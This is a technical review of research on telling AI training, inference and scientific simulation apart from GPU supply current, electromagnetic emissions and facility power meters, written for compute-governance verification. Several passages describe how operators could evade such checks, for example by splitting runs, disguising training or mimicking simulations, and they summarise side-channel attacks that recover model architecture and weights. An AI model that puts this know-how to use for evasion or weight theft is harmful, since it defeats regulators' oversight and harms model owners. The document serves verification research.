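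This limit depends on the meter. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) sampled a single GPU's current about 200,000 times a second at 16 bits, or about 960 million bits in five minutes. If the 1,000 chips split the batch equally, each chip's share of the text is only about 3.6 million bits. The recording has ample room for that much text, so counting bits can't rule out reconstructing it. The text may still be unrecoverable, since much of the recording is noise or repetition.

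A verifier only needs to choose among possible answers, which takes far less information than reconstructing the full text. Distinguishing AI training, AI inference and non-AI computing takes less than two bits. Picking one data set from a list of a million takes 20 bits, and deciding whether a run is permitted takes one. A slow meter's 96,000 bits are more than enough for any of these if the trace differs reliably between the answers. The counting argument rules out recovering the full text from a slow meter, but it can't show that purpose is hidden. That conclusion rests on the possibility that work done for different purposes produces matching traces.

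### What a reading does to a verifier's beliefs

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much a trace should change a verifier's mind. Bayes' rule states that

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true ÷ probability if it is false)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For example, suppose a detector has invented error rates: it flags 97% of training periods and wrongly flags 3% of other periods. Suppose 1% of all periods contain training. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 contain training, and the detector flags 97 of them. It also flags 297 of the other 9,900, so about 25% of the 394 flagged periods contain training.

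The likelihood ratio here is 97 to 3, or about 32. A second flag would raise the probability from 25% to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first flag's, but they may not be. Kimpson and colleagues stress that their facility-level detector responds to a periodic schedule rather than to training itself, so a non-training job with a similar rhythm could trigger it repeatedly.

Suppose the verifier already knows that a machine is training a model and puts the chance that the model is for a prohibited purpose at 1%. If permitted and prohibited runs are equally likely to produce the observed trace, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 1%. More traces of the same kind, however precise, don't change it.

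A trace can still affect beliefs about purpose indirectly. Suppose one training run in ten is for a prohibited purpose and no other kind of work is prohibited. A flag that raises the chance of training from 1% to 25% then raises the chance of prohibited work from 0.1% to 2.5%. The increase comes entirely from the evidence about workload class, and the one-in-ten figure has to come from a source other than the trace.

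### Scale, ownership and timing

One reply is that a verifier always has some context for a trace. The scale of a run, its timing and the owner of the machines are all evidence of purpose, and a trace helps establish at least the first two. A company that keeps 10,000 chips busy for three months is unlikely to be training an email filter. A biology laboratory that starts a large run soon after acquiring pathogen data raises a different concern from a weather service that runs the same job every night.

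This reply is sound, and the same arithmetic shows how strong such evidence could be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all prohibited runs use more than 10,000 chips for a month and only 1% of permitted runs do. Observing a run of that size gives a likelihood ratio of 50, which raises the probability that it is prohibited from 1% to about 34%.

A model's architecture can also be evidence of its purpose, since a network designed to predict protein structures differs from a language model. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which observers recovered a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions or its memory traffic. Knowing the architecture narrows the range of possible purposes, but it isn't enough to distinguish between two runs that share an architecture.

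All this evidence depends on how operators usually behave, and they can change their behaviour. An operator who knows that scale attracts attention can divide a run among several sites or rent machines through another company. Some worrying runs are also small. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 operations. A single A100 at 40% of its peak could finish that in under an hour, and an observer could not tell from such a short run what its examples contain.

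The original argument also still holds for runs that share the same context. If a large AI company trains two models of the same shape in the same month on the same machines, the scale, owner and timing are identical, and the trace gives the verifier no reason to suspect one run more than the other.

### Reinforcement learning as a mixed category

Even when a verifier correctly identifies a workload's physical class, that class may not match the category a rule regulates. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case, because it trains a model but spends much of its time on inference.

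*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each post-training step into three phases. In the first, called rollout, the model generates answers. In the second, other programs score them, sometimes with a forward pass through another model. Only the third phase includes a backward pass and changes the weights.

Rollout often takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for rollout, 7% for scoring and 22% for training on a task where another language model judged the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that rollout took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers could run to about 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%.

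Figures from 2026 vary as widely. *SortedRL* (2026) states that rollout can use 70% of computational resources at a limit of 16,000 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes its own measurements, found that rollout took 49% of the average step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. The survey attributes its lower figures partly to shorter answers. Rollout is the largest phase in all these measurements, but its share depends heavily on the task.

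Generation takes up a larger share of the run's time than of its arithmetic. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, leaving aside scoring and other extra work. It can still take most of the time because memory reads limit its speed. A rule that counts operations and a detector that measures hours would therefore produce very different estimates of how much of the run was inference.

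A training run can also include long phases that would not be labeled as training. Kimpson labels a five-second period of his recordings as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. The step counts even if the program discards the resulting update. SortedRL puts a single rollout for a 32-billion-weight reasoning model at 15 to 20 minutes. If the whole machine is generating text during that time, 180 to 240 consecutive five-second periods contain no training by this definition, although the machine is in the middle of a training run. A facility meter could likewise make three or four complete five-minute observations that contain no training.

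Some operators also separate the phases physically. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that generate answers on one group of machines while another group updates the model. Even a perfect classifier would detect only inference from a meter on the first group. California's rules include reinforcement learning in a model's computing total, so the work on both groups would be relevant. An agreement that left inference unrestricted might exempt most of the machines involved.

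The answers a model generates during training may preserve much of what it learned. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second representation of that learning, alongside the weights. An operator could store the answers and use them to train another model later or at another site. To decide whether generating them was part of a training run, a verifier would have to know where the text went, and a power trace doesn't show this.

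## Single-chip experiments: reading the workload class from supply current

Two training runs with different purposes can produce matching power traces, but training and inference are less likely to match because inference has no backward pass or optimizer update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether this difference is detectable in the current through a GPU's supply cable. Their classifier used five seconds of current data to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy.

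### One chip and 930 recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply wires of one Nvidia H200. The coil is a loop of wire that picks up the changing magnetic field around a conductor. It responds to fluctuations faster than about 34 cycles a second and doesn't register steady current. A recorder took roughly 10 million readings a second.

In each five-second recording, the chip repeated a single job without a break. The AI jobs used seventeen open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and the researchers ran each model in four ways. One was inference. The other three were forms of training:

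- Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model.
- Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones.
- Gradient accumulation processes several small batches before each optimizer update.

Repeating each combination ten times, and reloading the model each time, produced 680 recordings. Another 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

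The inference jobs were unusually similar to training. They ran only forward passes like those of prefill, at the model's training batch size, and generated no text. The two classes therefore shared much of their arithmetic.

Every non-AI workload except the idle chip repeated one basic operation. Four multiplied dense matrices. Two computed Fourier transforms, which many physics simulations use. Others sorted numbers, generated random numbers, multiplied a matrix that was mostly zeros, or copied data. A few, including convolution and layer normalisation, are standard steps in neural networks, but here the chip ran each one on its own.

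### How the classifier works

The classifier reduces each recording to 30 numbers, called features. Of these, 22 describe the spectrum, which is the way the fluctuations in current divide among frequencies. Fourteen of the spectral features are shares of the total in successive frequency bands between 20 hertz and 8 megahertz:

bₖ = Pₖ / (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₁₄)

Here Pₖ is the squared size of the fluctuations in band k. If every reading doubles, each Pₖ quadruples and the shares stay the same. The remaining spectral features describe the spectrum's shape, including its centre and spread.

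The other eight features describe rhythm. To calculate them, the program divides the recording into two-millisecond frames and finds the typical size of the fluctuations in each. The resulting series, called the envelope, can show a once-a-second rhythm even when the probe misses slow changes, because the fast fluctuations grow and shrink during each training step. The features include how often the envelope repeats, how regularly it repeats and how much of the time the signal is quiet. "Quiet" is relative to the lowest and highest levels in the same recording, so these features don't depend on absolute size either.

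A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then turns the features into a label. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests. One tree might test whether more than 60% of the fluctuation is below 2 kilohertz, then whether the envelope repeats at least once a second, and end at the label "training". (These thresholds are invented.) The fitting procedure chooses the tests that best separate labelled examples. It builds each tree from a different random sample of examples and considers a random selection of features for each test, so that the trees make different mistakes. The forest's answer is the most common label among its trees. Gargiulo and Kulp used one forest to separate AI from non-AI work, and then another to separate training from inference.

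To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, the researchers divided the recordings into five groups, keeping all recordings of a given language model in the same group. They fitted the classifier to four groups, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every group had been tested. The average accuracy over eight such rotations was 96.6%. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

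Gargiulo and Kulp also report an average F1 score of 0.955. For a single class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of recordings correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it and FN the number wrongly left out. The average gives the three classes equal weight, so errors in the two smaller ones, inference and non-AI, count for more than they do in the accuracy figure.

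An accuracy of 96.6% means about 32 wrong answers in 930. The ten repetitions of each job probably resemble one another closely, so it may be better to treat the collection as 93 jobs, with errors equivalent to about three of them. Gargiulo and Kulp don't break the errors down by workload, so we can't tell whether the classifier ever mistook a dense matrix multiplication or a Fourier transform for AI. Their two scores imply only that some errors involved inference, because the average F1 score would have been about 0.97 if every error had confused training with non-AI work.

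Kimpson fitted a forest of the same design to 300 separate recordings and obtained an average F1 score of 0.933. This makes a chance result less likely, but the test used the same type of GPU and probe at the same hosting company, so it adds no evidence about other hardware.

### Why the optimizer update stands out

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update is the main thing that makes training recognisable. The envelope stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes. During the update, the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory, so the fluctuations in current shrink, the envelope dips briefly and the spectrum changes.

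The spectra of the phases fit this account. Frequencies above 20 kilohertz contributed 0.41% of the fluctuation in forward passes and 0.39% in inference, as one would expect from nearly identical work. The share was 0.45% in backward passes and 1.47% in optimizer updates. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz.

A rough calculation gives the length of the dip. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, and the optimizer keeps two running averages for each, with all values stored as 16-bit numbers. For each weight, the chip reads the weight, its correction and the two averages, then writes back the weight and the averages. It therefore moves seven numbers, or 14 bytes, per weight, which comes to 112 gigabytes for the whole model. The H200's memory can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update takes at least 23 milliseconds. Even a recorder taking 38,000 readings a second would collect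 nearly 900 in that time.

LoRA shortens each update by changing only a small fraction of the weights, and gradient accumulation makes updates less frequent. The classifier still had a good chance of registering an update because the researchers chose settings that ensured every training recording contained at least one complete update. For two of the models with the longest cycles, each with 13 or 14 billion weights, a gradient accumulation cycle took 1.24 seconds, so a recording contained about four cycles.

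### Class without a measure of intensity

In this experiment, the classifier identified the kind of work in nearly every recording without a direct measure of how much power the chip drew. The probe did not measure the steady current, which accounts for the average power, and the features left out the size of the remaining fluctuations. A chip drawing 200 watts and one drawing 500 would give the same 30 feature values if their currents fluctuated in the same pattern.

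This is strong evidence against the idea that work built on the same dense arithmetic looks alike, on which the usual claim partly rests. A workload is a sequence of operations, with pauses and changes of pace between them, and the sequence differs between classes even when the main operation is the same. A meter that reported only the average power would lose this information, so the class is hard to identify from such a meter partly because of how the meter works.

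The features may still carry some indirect information about intensity. For example, a chip that reaches its power limit slows its clock, which would lengthen each step and change the rhythm. A verifier who knew how many operations each training step took could also estimate the total computation by counting the steps in the envelope and multiplying. But the operations per step depend on the size of the model and the batch, which the classifier doesn't estimate.

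The experiment does not affect the argument about purpose, because the classifier had three labels, and training a model to help with cyberattacks would fall under "training" like any other training run.

Fast sampling turned out to matter less than one might expect. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate in stages, to 1/256 of the original, and fitted the classifier again at each stage. These are some of the results:

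| Readings per second | Accuracy | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Accuracy fell by two percentage points between the fastest rate and the slowest. It was lowest at the second-slowest rate, which suggests that differences of two or three points may be partly due to chance. The small loss makes sense, because 38,000 readings a second are enough to follow frequencies up to 19 kilohertz, and nearly all of the fluctuation was below 20 kilohertz.

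These results don't extend to facility meters, because even the slowest sampling rate tested was tens of thousands of times faster than one reading a second. Since the phases differ most below 200 hertz, several hundred readings a second might be enough for a single chip, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test a rate that low.

### What electromagnetic measurements have recovered

Security researchers who study the theft of commercial models have recovered much more than the workload class from the fields around a GPU. They usually try to recover the network's architecture (the types, order and dimensions of its layers) and its weights.

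In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second while the chip ran a neural network. A GPU finishes one operation in a network before it starts the next, so the signal drops sharply between them. The researchers' program used this pattern to label each moment with an operation, with 96.8% accuracy. It then estimated the dimensions of each layer and adjusted the estimates so that every layer's output fitted the next layer's input. It recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks.

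Although the method required no prior knowledge of the network, it needed the dimensions of the input and a similar GPU on which to record labelled examples beforehand. Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input but not on the data values. The small differences in power that Gregersen and colleagues traced to those values evidently didn't matter at this level of detail.

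A network's architecture doesn't show what the network has learned. To check their reconstructions, Maia and colleagues trained the copies on the same images as the originals. A copy of one 101-layer network classified 91.9% of test images correctly, against 91.6% for the original. Training the copy required the image data set, which the magnetic signal hadn't supplied.

More recently, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, greatly extended the range by using a radio antenna up to 6 metres from the GPU, in some tests on the other side of a wall. Parts of a GPU, including the clocks that time its memory, constantly emit radio signals. Memory traffic makes those signals stronger or weaker, and the traffic follows the network's layers. On five consumer GPUs, the method identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated their dimensions with 94.0% accuracy.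 The observer doesn't need to know the network, the input size or the batch size, although the method works best when the observer knows the GPU model.

A hall where thousands of GPUs emit similar signals at once would be a much harder setting than a single computer, but these results support the idea that a verifier could learn a model's architecture from outside the machine.

Recovering weights requires far more access. The attacker guesses the value of a weight, calculates how the chip's power should vary over many known inputs if the guess is right, and keeps the guess that best matches the measurements. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so trying them all is easy, but thousands of other operations run at the same time and add noise that hides the effect. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey published in 2026, describes an earlier attack that took about 15 million recordings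 over ten days. The attacker needed physical access to a small Nvidia board, knowledge of the architecture and the freedom to choose the inputs.

In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered weights from a GPU's tensor cores. Earlier attacks had worked only on the general-purpose units. The researchers put a probe next to the bare silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board, and took 20 billion readings a second. The target network had two layers of 32 filters each, and they knew its inputs. They also picked up emissions from a language model on a larger consumer GPU from one metre away, through glass, but they describe this part as exploratory.

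Unlike the workload class, a model's weights can help show its purpose, because anyone who has all of them can run the model and test what it does. Measurements close to a chip could therefore reveal something about purpose in principle, but two small layers are far from a model with billions of weights. The attacks also combine many measurements of the same weights, whereas training changes the weights at every step. A verifier who could choose a model's inputs and see its answers could test the model without a probe.

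### From one chip to a data centre

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one H200 and say they have not yet established whether the method works on other devices. The magnetic-sensor experiments by Maia and colleagues give some idea of what to expect. Accuracy barely changed when they prepared their program on one card and tested it on another of the same model. It stayed fairly high between similar models, but was poor when they prepared the program on newer GPUs and tested it on an older one.

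The models were also small by current standards, and each fitted on a single chip, which carried out the whole optimizer update. Operators of large clusters often divide the update among their chips. If 1,000 chips shared the 23-millisecond update in the example above, each chip's part could take as little as 23 microseconds, less than the interval between readings at the slowest rate in the table. Waiting for other chips might affect the current in a different way, but researchers can't measure that effect on a single GPU.

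Long training steps would also make the update easy to miss. If a step takes 20 seconds, only about a quarter of five-second recordings will contain the update, so the verifier would have to record for longer or combine several recordings.

The range of workloads was also narrow. The inference jobs left out decode. Like the optimizer update, decode spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the results for prefill may not apply to it. None of the non-AI workloads was a complete scientific application, which might alternate between several operations in a regular rhythm, as training does. All the training was of language models. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another study of a single GPU, includes training an image-recognition network, because its aim is to distinguish language-model training from other kinds.

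All of these figures come from operators who did not try to hide anything. When researchers deliberately disguised training, detection fell to 43% in the worst case that Rahman and Tajdari tested. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, it fell to between 48% and 88%, but a further check raised it to at least 98%.

The experiment also required someone to fit the probe inside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. The probe would also need protection against tampering. At two bytes per reading, sampling 10,000 GPUs at the full rate would produce about 195 gigabytes of data a second. At 38,000 readings a second per GPU, the total would be about 0.76 gigabytes a second, which a few ordinary servers could process.

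## Supercomputers: whether scientific simulation looks like AI training

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier separated AI work from 25 non-AI workloads on one GPU, but each of those workloads, except the idle chip, repeated a single operation. Complete scientific programs alternate between many operations, and supercomputers run them beside AI jobs every day. Most climate models don't use the dense arithmetic of AI training, although climate simulation is the example of such work in the usual claim about power traces. Some other simulations come much closer to AI.

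### What a climate model computes

A conventional climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into cells and stores numbers for each one, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. ICON, a German weather and climate model, covers the globe with triangles and stacks layers of cells on top of them. The program moves forward in steps of seconds or minutes, recalculating each cell from its own values and its neighbours' because heat and moisture can't travel far in one step.

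The spread of heat is a simple case. If each cell exchanges heat with six neighbours, its new temperature is

T′ = T + k(T₁ + T₂ + … + T₆ − 6T)

where T is the old temperature, T₁ to T₆ are the neighbours' temperatures, and k depends on the material, the cell size and the length of the step. This takes nine operations, five of them to add up the neighbours. At best, the chip fetches each old temperature from memory once and writes each new one once. With 64-bit numbers, which are common in scientific work, that is 16 bytes per cell, so the arithmetic intensity is about 0.56 operations per byte. Multiplying two tables of 64-bit numbers with 4,096 rows can reach about 340.

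The difference comes from how often the chip can reuse a number. Each entry in the matrix multiplication takes part in 4,096 products, while each temperature in the heat calculation takes part in only seven updates before the program works through the rest of the grid and returns to that cell. A global grid with cells 10 kilometres wide and 90 layers has about 460 million cells, so a single variable takes up 3.7 gigabytes, which is far too much for an A100's largest cache of 40 megabytes.

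Memory therefore limits the speed. In this example, the smaller A100 can reach about 0.87 trillion operations a second, which is 9% of the 64-bit peak of its general-purpose units and 0.3% of the 16-bit peak of its tensor cores.

A real climate model is more varied, because its calculations of clouds and radiation do more arithmetic per cell and each processor has to exchange values with the processors that handle neighbouring regions. The program also repeats its steps in a fixed order, so its power can rise and fall regularly, as it does during AI training, which makes a regular rhythm weak evidence of AI work.

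A verifier who mistook such a simulation for dense AI arithmetic would greatly overestimate the amount of computation. Suppose the A100 draws 200 watts while it updates the grid. Subtracting about 60 watts of overhead and dividing by 0.51 picojoules, the lowest energy measured for an additional operation, gives roughly 270 trillion operations a second, which is about 300 times the true figure.

### Two benchmarks on one machine

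Supercomputer centres measure this gap with two standard benchmarks. HPL solves a dense system of linear equations, in which every unknown can appear in every equation, and spends most of its time multiplying dense matrices. HPCG solves a system that describes a three-dimensional grid, where each equation involves one point and at most 26 neighbours. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an initial guess through repeated passes over the data. For each non-zero entry, a typical program reads an 8-byte value and a 4-byte position, then does one multiplication and one addition, for an intensity of about 0.17 operations per byte.

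El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ranked first on both benchmarks in June 2025. Using 64-bit numbers, it performed about 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second on HPL, about 63% of its theoretical peak, and about 1.74 × 10^16 on HPCG, about 0.6% of the peak.

El Capitan would need almost two years to perform 10^26 operations at its HPL speed and about 180 years at its HPCG speed. HPCG is only a rough substitute for a climate model, but 180 years is so long that a conventional simulation is very unlikely to reach the American reporting thresholds on any existing machine. If a verifier could confirm that a site ran only such simulations, the verifier would hardly need to count their operations.

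HPL, though, is also non-AI work, and it consists mostly of dense matrix multiplication. Programs that resemble HPL are a better test of the usual claim than climate models are.

### Simulations that draw power like AI

*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 workloads from science, graph analysis and machine learning to help operators choose clock limits for unfamiliar programs. The researchers measured the power draw of AMD's MI300X GPU every one or two milliseconds. On Nvidia A100s, they separately measured how busy each workload kept the arithmetic units and the memory.

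To compare power, they discarded readings below half the chip's rated limit and sorted the rest into bands, each a tenth of the limit wide. The bands extend to twice the limit because GPUs can briefly exceed it. Each workload then has a list of numbers, which are the shares of its readings in each band. The distance between two lists u and v is

d = 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|)

where u · v multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with no band in common have a distance of 1. As an example with invented figures, suppose one job has 20% of its readings in one band and 80% in the next, while another has 30% and 70%. The distance between them is about 0.01.

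The workloads formed three groups. The highest-power group contained text generation with LLaMA, image generation with Stable Diffusion and three physics codes. Of the physics codes, LAMMPS simulates the motion of atoms, LULESH simulates the flow of a material through a mesh of cells, and LSMS calculates the properties of materials from first principles. For every workload in this group except LSMS, about 90% of the power readings exceeded the chip's rated limit.

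LSMS is a dense linear algebra code, and the only part of it that runs on the GPU is matrix inversion. LAMMPS was in the same high-power group, but it mostly calculates forces between atoms. Jain and colleagues attribute the high power to heavy use of the arithmetic units, which doesn't require matrix multiplication. So a high power reading alone can't show that a chip is multiplying matrices, let alone running AI.

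Programs limited by memory usually drew less power. In the lowest group, more than 70% of the readings were well below the power limit. A climate model might belong in this group, but that is uncertain because the larger version of LULESH, which also updates a mesh of cells, was in the highest group.

The middle group included a training run of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. It also included OpenFold, which predicts protein structures, DeePMD, which uses a neural network to simulate molecules, and the larger of two runs of MILC, a simulation of the forces between quarks. Jain and colleagues later introduced an inference job using a language model new to the study, Qwen1.5-MoE. Of the known workloads, the larger MILC run had the most similar power, at a distance of 0.01.

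A verifier who knew only how often a chip reached each power level could therefore confuse AI with a physics simulation. But the method ignores the order of the readings, which can differ greatly within a group and makes LLaMA and LSMS easy to tell apart. A LLaMA run took a few seconds, with a prefill phase of about one second followed by a longer decode phase. Each LSMS cycle took tens of seconds, and the GPU stayed near its idle draw of 170 watts for most of that time, with occasional bursts, because ordinary processors did the rest of the calculation.

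Whether arithmetic or memory limits a job's speed doesn't reliably separate AI from science either. On the A100, M-PSDNS, a fluid-dynamics benchmark that represents the flow as a sum of waves, counted as compute-intensive. The LLaMA-2 training run counted as memory-intensive, although Jain and colleagues had reduced its size to fit the cluster's time limits. Problem size can also change the result. A small MILC run was limited by memory, while a larger one used arithmetic and memory more evenly.

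Lowering the clock speed is another way to find out what limits a job. When Jain and colleagues reduced the MI300X's maximum clock speed from 2,100 to 1,300 megahertz, DeePMD slowed by 34%, while two graph-search programs hardly changed. LLaMA's prefill also slowed, but its decode was largely unaffected. A verifier who controlled the clock could use this response as a test, but the test would group prefill with DeePMD and decode with the graph searches.

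### Low-precision arithmetic and neural simulations

Scientific programs often need 64-bit numbers and AI training uses shorter ones, so number format could help distinguish them, but emulation can remove this difference. For example, *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* describes a way to imitate 32-bit arithmetic with 16-bit operations, which run on the same kind of circuits as AI.

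The method splits each number into shorter pieces. If a = a₁ + a₂ and b = b₁ + b₂, then

ab = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

so one long multiplication becomes four short ones, and the program can skip any that affect only digits it doesn't need. The same algebra applies to 64-bit numbers, which carry 53 significant binary digits. Splitting those into 8-bit pieces takes seven pieces per number and up to 49 short multiplications. A dense linear algebra code that worked this way would load the tensor cores much as a neural network does. The method offers little to a grid update like the one above, because memory already limits its speed.

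Emulation changes which circuits do the arithmetic, but it doesn't add a backward pass or an optimizer update. A fast probe near the chip might therefore still distinguish an emulated physics code from training, though nobody has reported testing this.

Scientific work can also be AI training. A weather service that trains a neural network on past weather runs the same training steps as any other AI developer. A classifier that labels the job "training" is correct, even though the job's purpose is to forecast the weather.

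### Recognising jobs from their power

Three studies used the order of power readings to recognise jobs on scientific machines. Copos and Peisert (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2020) and Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, 2021) tried to identify the program that was running. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (*Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, 2024) grouped jobs with similar patterns of power use.

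| Study | Machine | Readings | Job types | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Rack of 36 servers without GPUs | 120 per second | 10 | F1 from 0.06 to 1.00 | Name of the program |
| Köhler and colleagues | One IBM server, no GPUs used | 200 per second stated, 20 implied | 6 | Average F1 of 0.98, or 0.85 with varied settings | Name of the program |
| Karimi and colleagues | Summit supercomputer | 1 per second, averaged over 10 seconds | 119 | Accuracy of 86% to 93% | Group of similar jobs |

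Copos and Peisert wanted to catch people who misuse research computers, such as the researchers caught in 2014 mining digital currency on a machine funded by the US National Science Foundation. They metered the power supply of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran 12 benchmark programs 50 times each. Two programs finished too quickly to score. For the other ten, they divided each recording into two-second windows, calculated 24 features per window, and gave a random forest four consecutive windows at a time.

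The forest identified three of the ten programs perfectly and another three with F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.95, but it did badly on programs whose current hardly varied. It found only 3% of the samples of CG, a conjugate gradient program, and often confused CG with EP, which generates random numbers. CG spends much of its time waiting for memory and EP needs very little memory traffic, so the two are at opposite ends of the range of arithmetic intensity. A steady current on that rack therefore didn't show which kind of program was running.

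Real racks often run several jobs at once. To imitate this, Copos and Peisert added recordings of other programs to that of the one they wanted to find. Average accuracy fell as they added more, but some programs were affected less than others. MINIFE, which solves equations on a mesh, used the machine heavily enough to stand out, and they could still identify it with precision and recall of about 93% when ten others were in the mixture.

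Köhler and colleagues adapted this approach to a single server with two ten-core processors. They measured power outside the machine and matched each new sample to the most similar labelled one. With fixed settings, they almost always identified the program correctly. The average F1 score fell to 0.85 for a second version of the same benchmarks, run with varying numbers of parallel processes. The table gives two sampling rates because the paper states 200 readings a second but reports 6,000 readings for a five-minute run, which is 20 a second.

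In a preliminary test by the same team, the classifier distinguished between two versions of the benchmarks with an F1 score of 0.88. The versions solve the same problems but coordinate their parallel work differently, so a trace depends partly on how a program is written. Training runs with different purposes can share a trace, and this test shows that programs with the same scientific purpose can also leave different ones.

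Both studies tested the classifier on new runs of programs that were already in its training data. That is easier than recognising the training of an unfamiliar AI model, which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did. Neither study included AI jobs, so their scores don't measure how well power traces distinguish them from scientific jobs.

### A year of jobs on Summit

Karimi and colleagues studied real users' jobs on Summit, a GPU supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. For each job, they averaged the power across its servers and calculated 186 features, including the average power and the number of rises and falls of various sizes. They used a neural network to condense these features to ten, then a clustering program to look for groups of similar jobs.

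The researchers started with about 200,000 jobs from 2021 and kept 119 groups containing about 60,000 of them. The rest didn't fit a cluster that was large and uniform enough. The accuracy figures cover only the 60,000 grouped jobs. Because no independent labels were available, the figures measure how often a second program put test jobs in the groups that clustering had already chosen. An accuracy of 86% therefore doesn't show that the program could identify what 86% of the users were doing.

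The patterns also changed over time. A version fitted to nine months of data correctly classified 92% of jobs from known groups in the following month, but 49% over the following three months. Another version could label jobs as unfamiliar, and did so for between 82% and 91% of jobs from new groups. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), a conference paper on the same system, reports more than 85% for this task. A verifier could use this label to decide which jobs to inspect, but the label alone doesn't show whether a new job is AI or a new simulation.

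When Karimi and colleagues sorted the jobs by scientific field, most aerodynamics jobs and most machine-learning jobs fell into the same broad category, high-power and compute-intensive. Aerodynamics often involves simulating air flow, so this is some evidence that fluid simulations can draw about as much power as machine learning. However, the broad categories are much coarser than the 119 groups, so the two fields may have had different power patterns within the shared category. The label "compute-intensive" also comes from the power profiles, not from a count of operations.

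Ten-second averages also hide the rhythm of training steps that last about a second, so steady training and steady simulation may both appear as a nearly flat line.

### Which simulations could pass for training

Kimpson's test on a single GPU is the most direct comparison of dense non-AI work with training. Kimpson ran a classifier for nearly an hour on non-AI jobs, a category that included dense matrix multiplication, memory-limited operations and jobs designed to have a regular rhythm. It never flagged them as training, so dense arithmetic and a regular rhythm aren't always enough to make a job look like training. But the classifier had already learned from similar jobs on the same chip, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to an unfamiliar physics code.

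A conventional climate model should be easier to distinguish from training than those jobs, since it also spends less of its time on dense arithmetic. This is an inference from how the programs work, because none of these studies recorded a complete climate model and a large training run on the same machine, and at least one mesh-based simulation, LULESH, can draw as much power as AI inference. A verifier with fast readings close to the chip would have a good chance of distinguishing most grid-based simulations and many dense linear algebra codes from training, but could easily confuse some of them with training if it had only average power or ten-second readings.

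Kimpson points out that all three job-recognition studies assume nobody is trying to hide their work. Copos and Peisert explicitly leave out users who disguise a program. An operator who wanted to pass off training as science would benefit from the variety of legitimate jobs on a machine like Summit, where more than half of the jobs in the year's sample fitted none of the 119 groups. A verifier that accepted every pattern some simulation might produce would leave the operator many patterns to imitate, while one that treated every unfamiliar pattern as suspicious would have to investigate many ordinary scientific jobs.

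## Clusters and facility meters: telling training from inference

The probe that detected training on a single chip took about 10 million readings a second. A facility meter is much easier to install but far too slow to follow an optimizer update. It may still register the rhythm of iterations in a large training run, whose GPUs slow down and speed up together.

### Measurements from clusters and servers

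In *POLCA* (2023), Patel, Choukse and other engineers at Microsoft Azure compared a large cloud provider's production clusters that trained language models with those that answered users' requests. They measured the power of whole rows of racks as a share of provisioned power, the amount the operator has reserved for the row.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest power | 97% | 79% |
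| Largest rise within 2 seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily rhythm with small short-term changes |

On a row with one megawatt of provisioned power, the largest two-second rises would be 375 kilowatts for training and 90 kilowatts for inference. Inference power was also steady over 40 seconds, rising by at most 11.8%.

These figures are maximums from clusters of three years ago, and Patel and colleagues released only part of the data. The figures show how different training and inference can look on a shared power supply, but a verifier would also need to know how often a five-minute stretch of ordinary training contains a large power swing.

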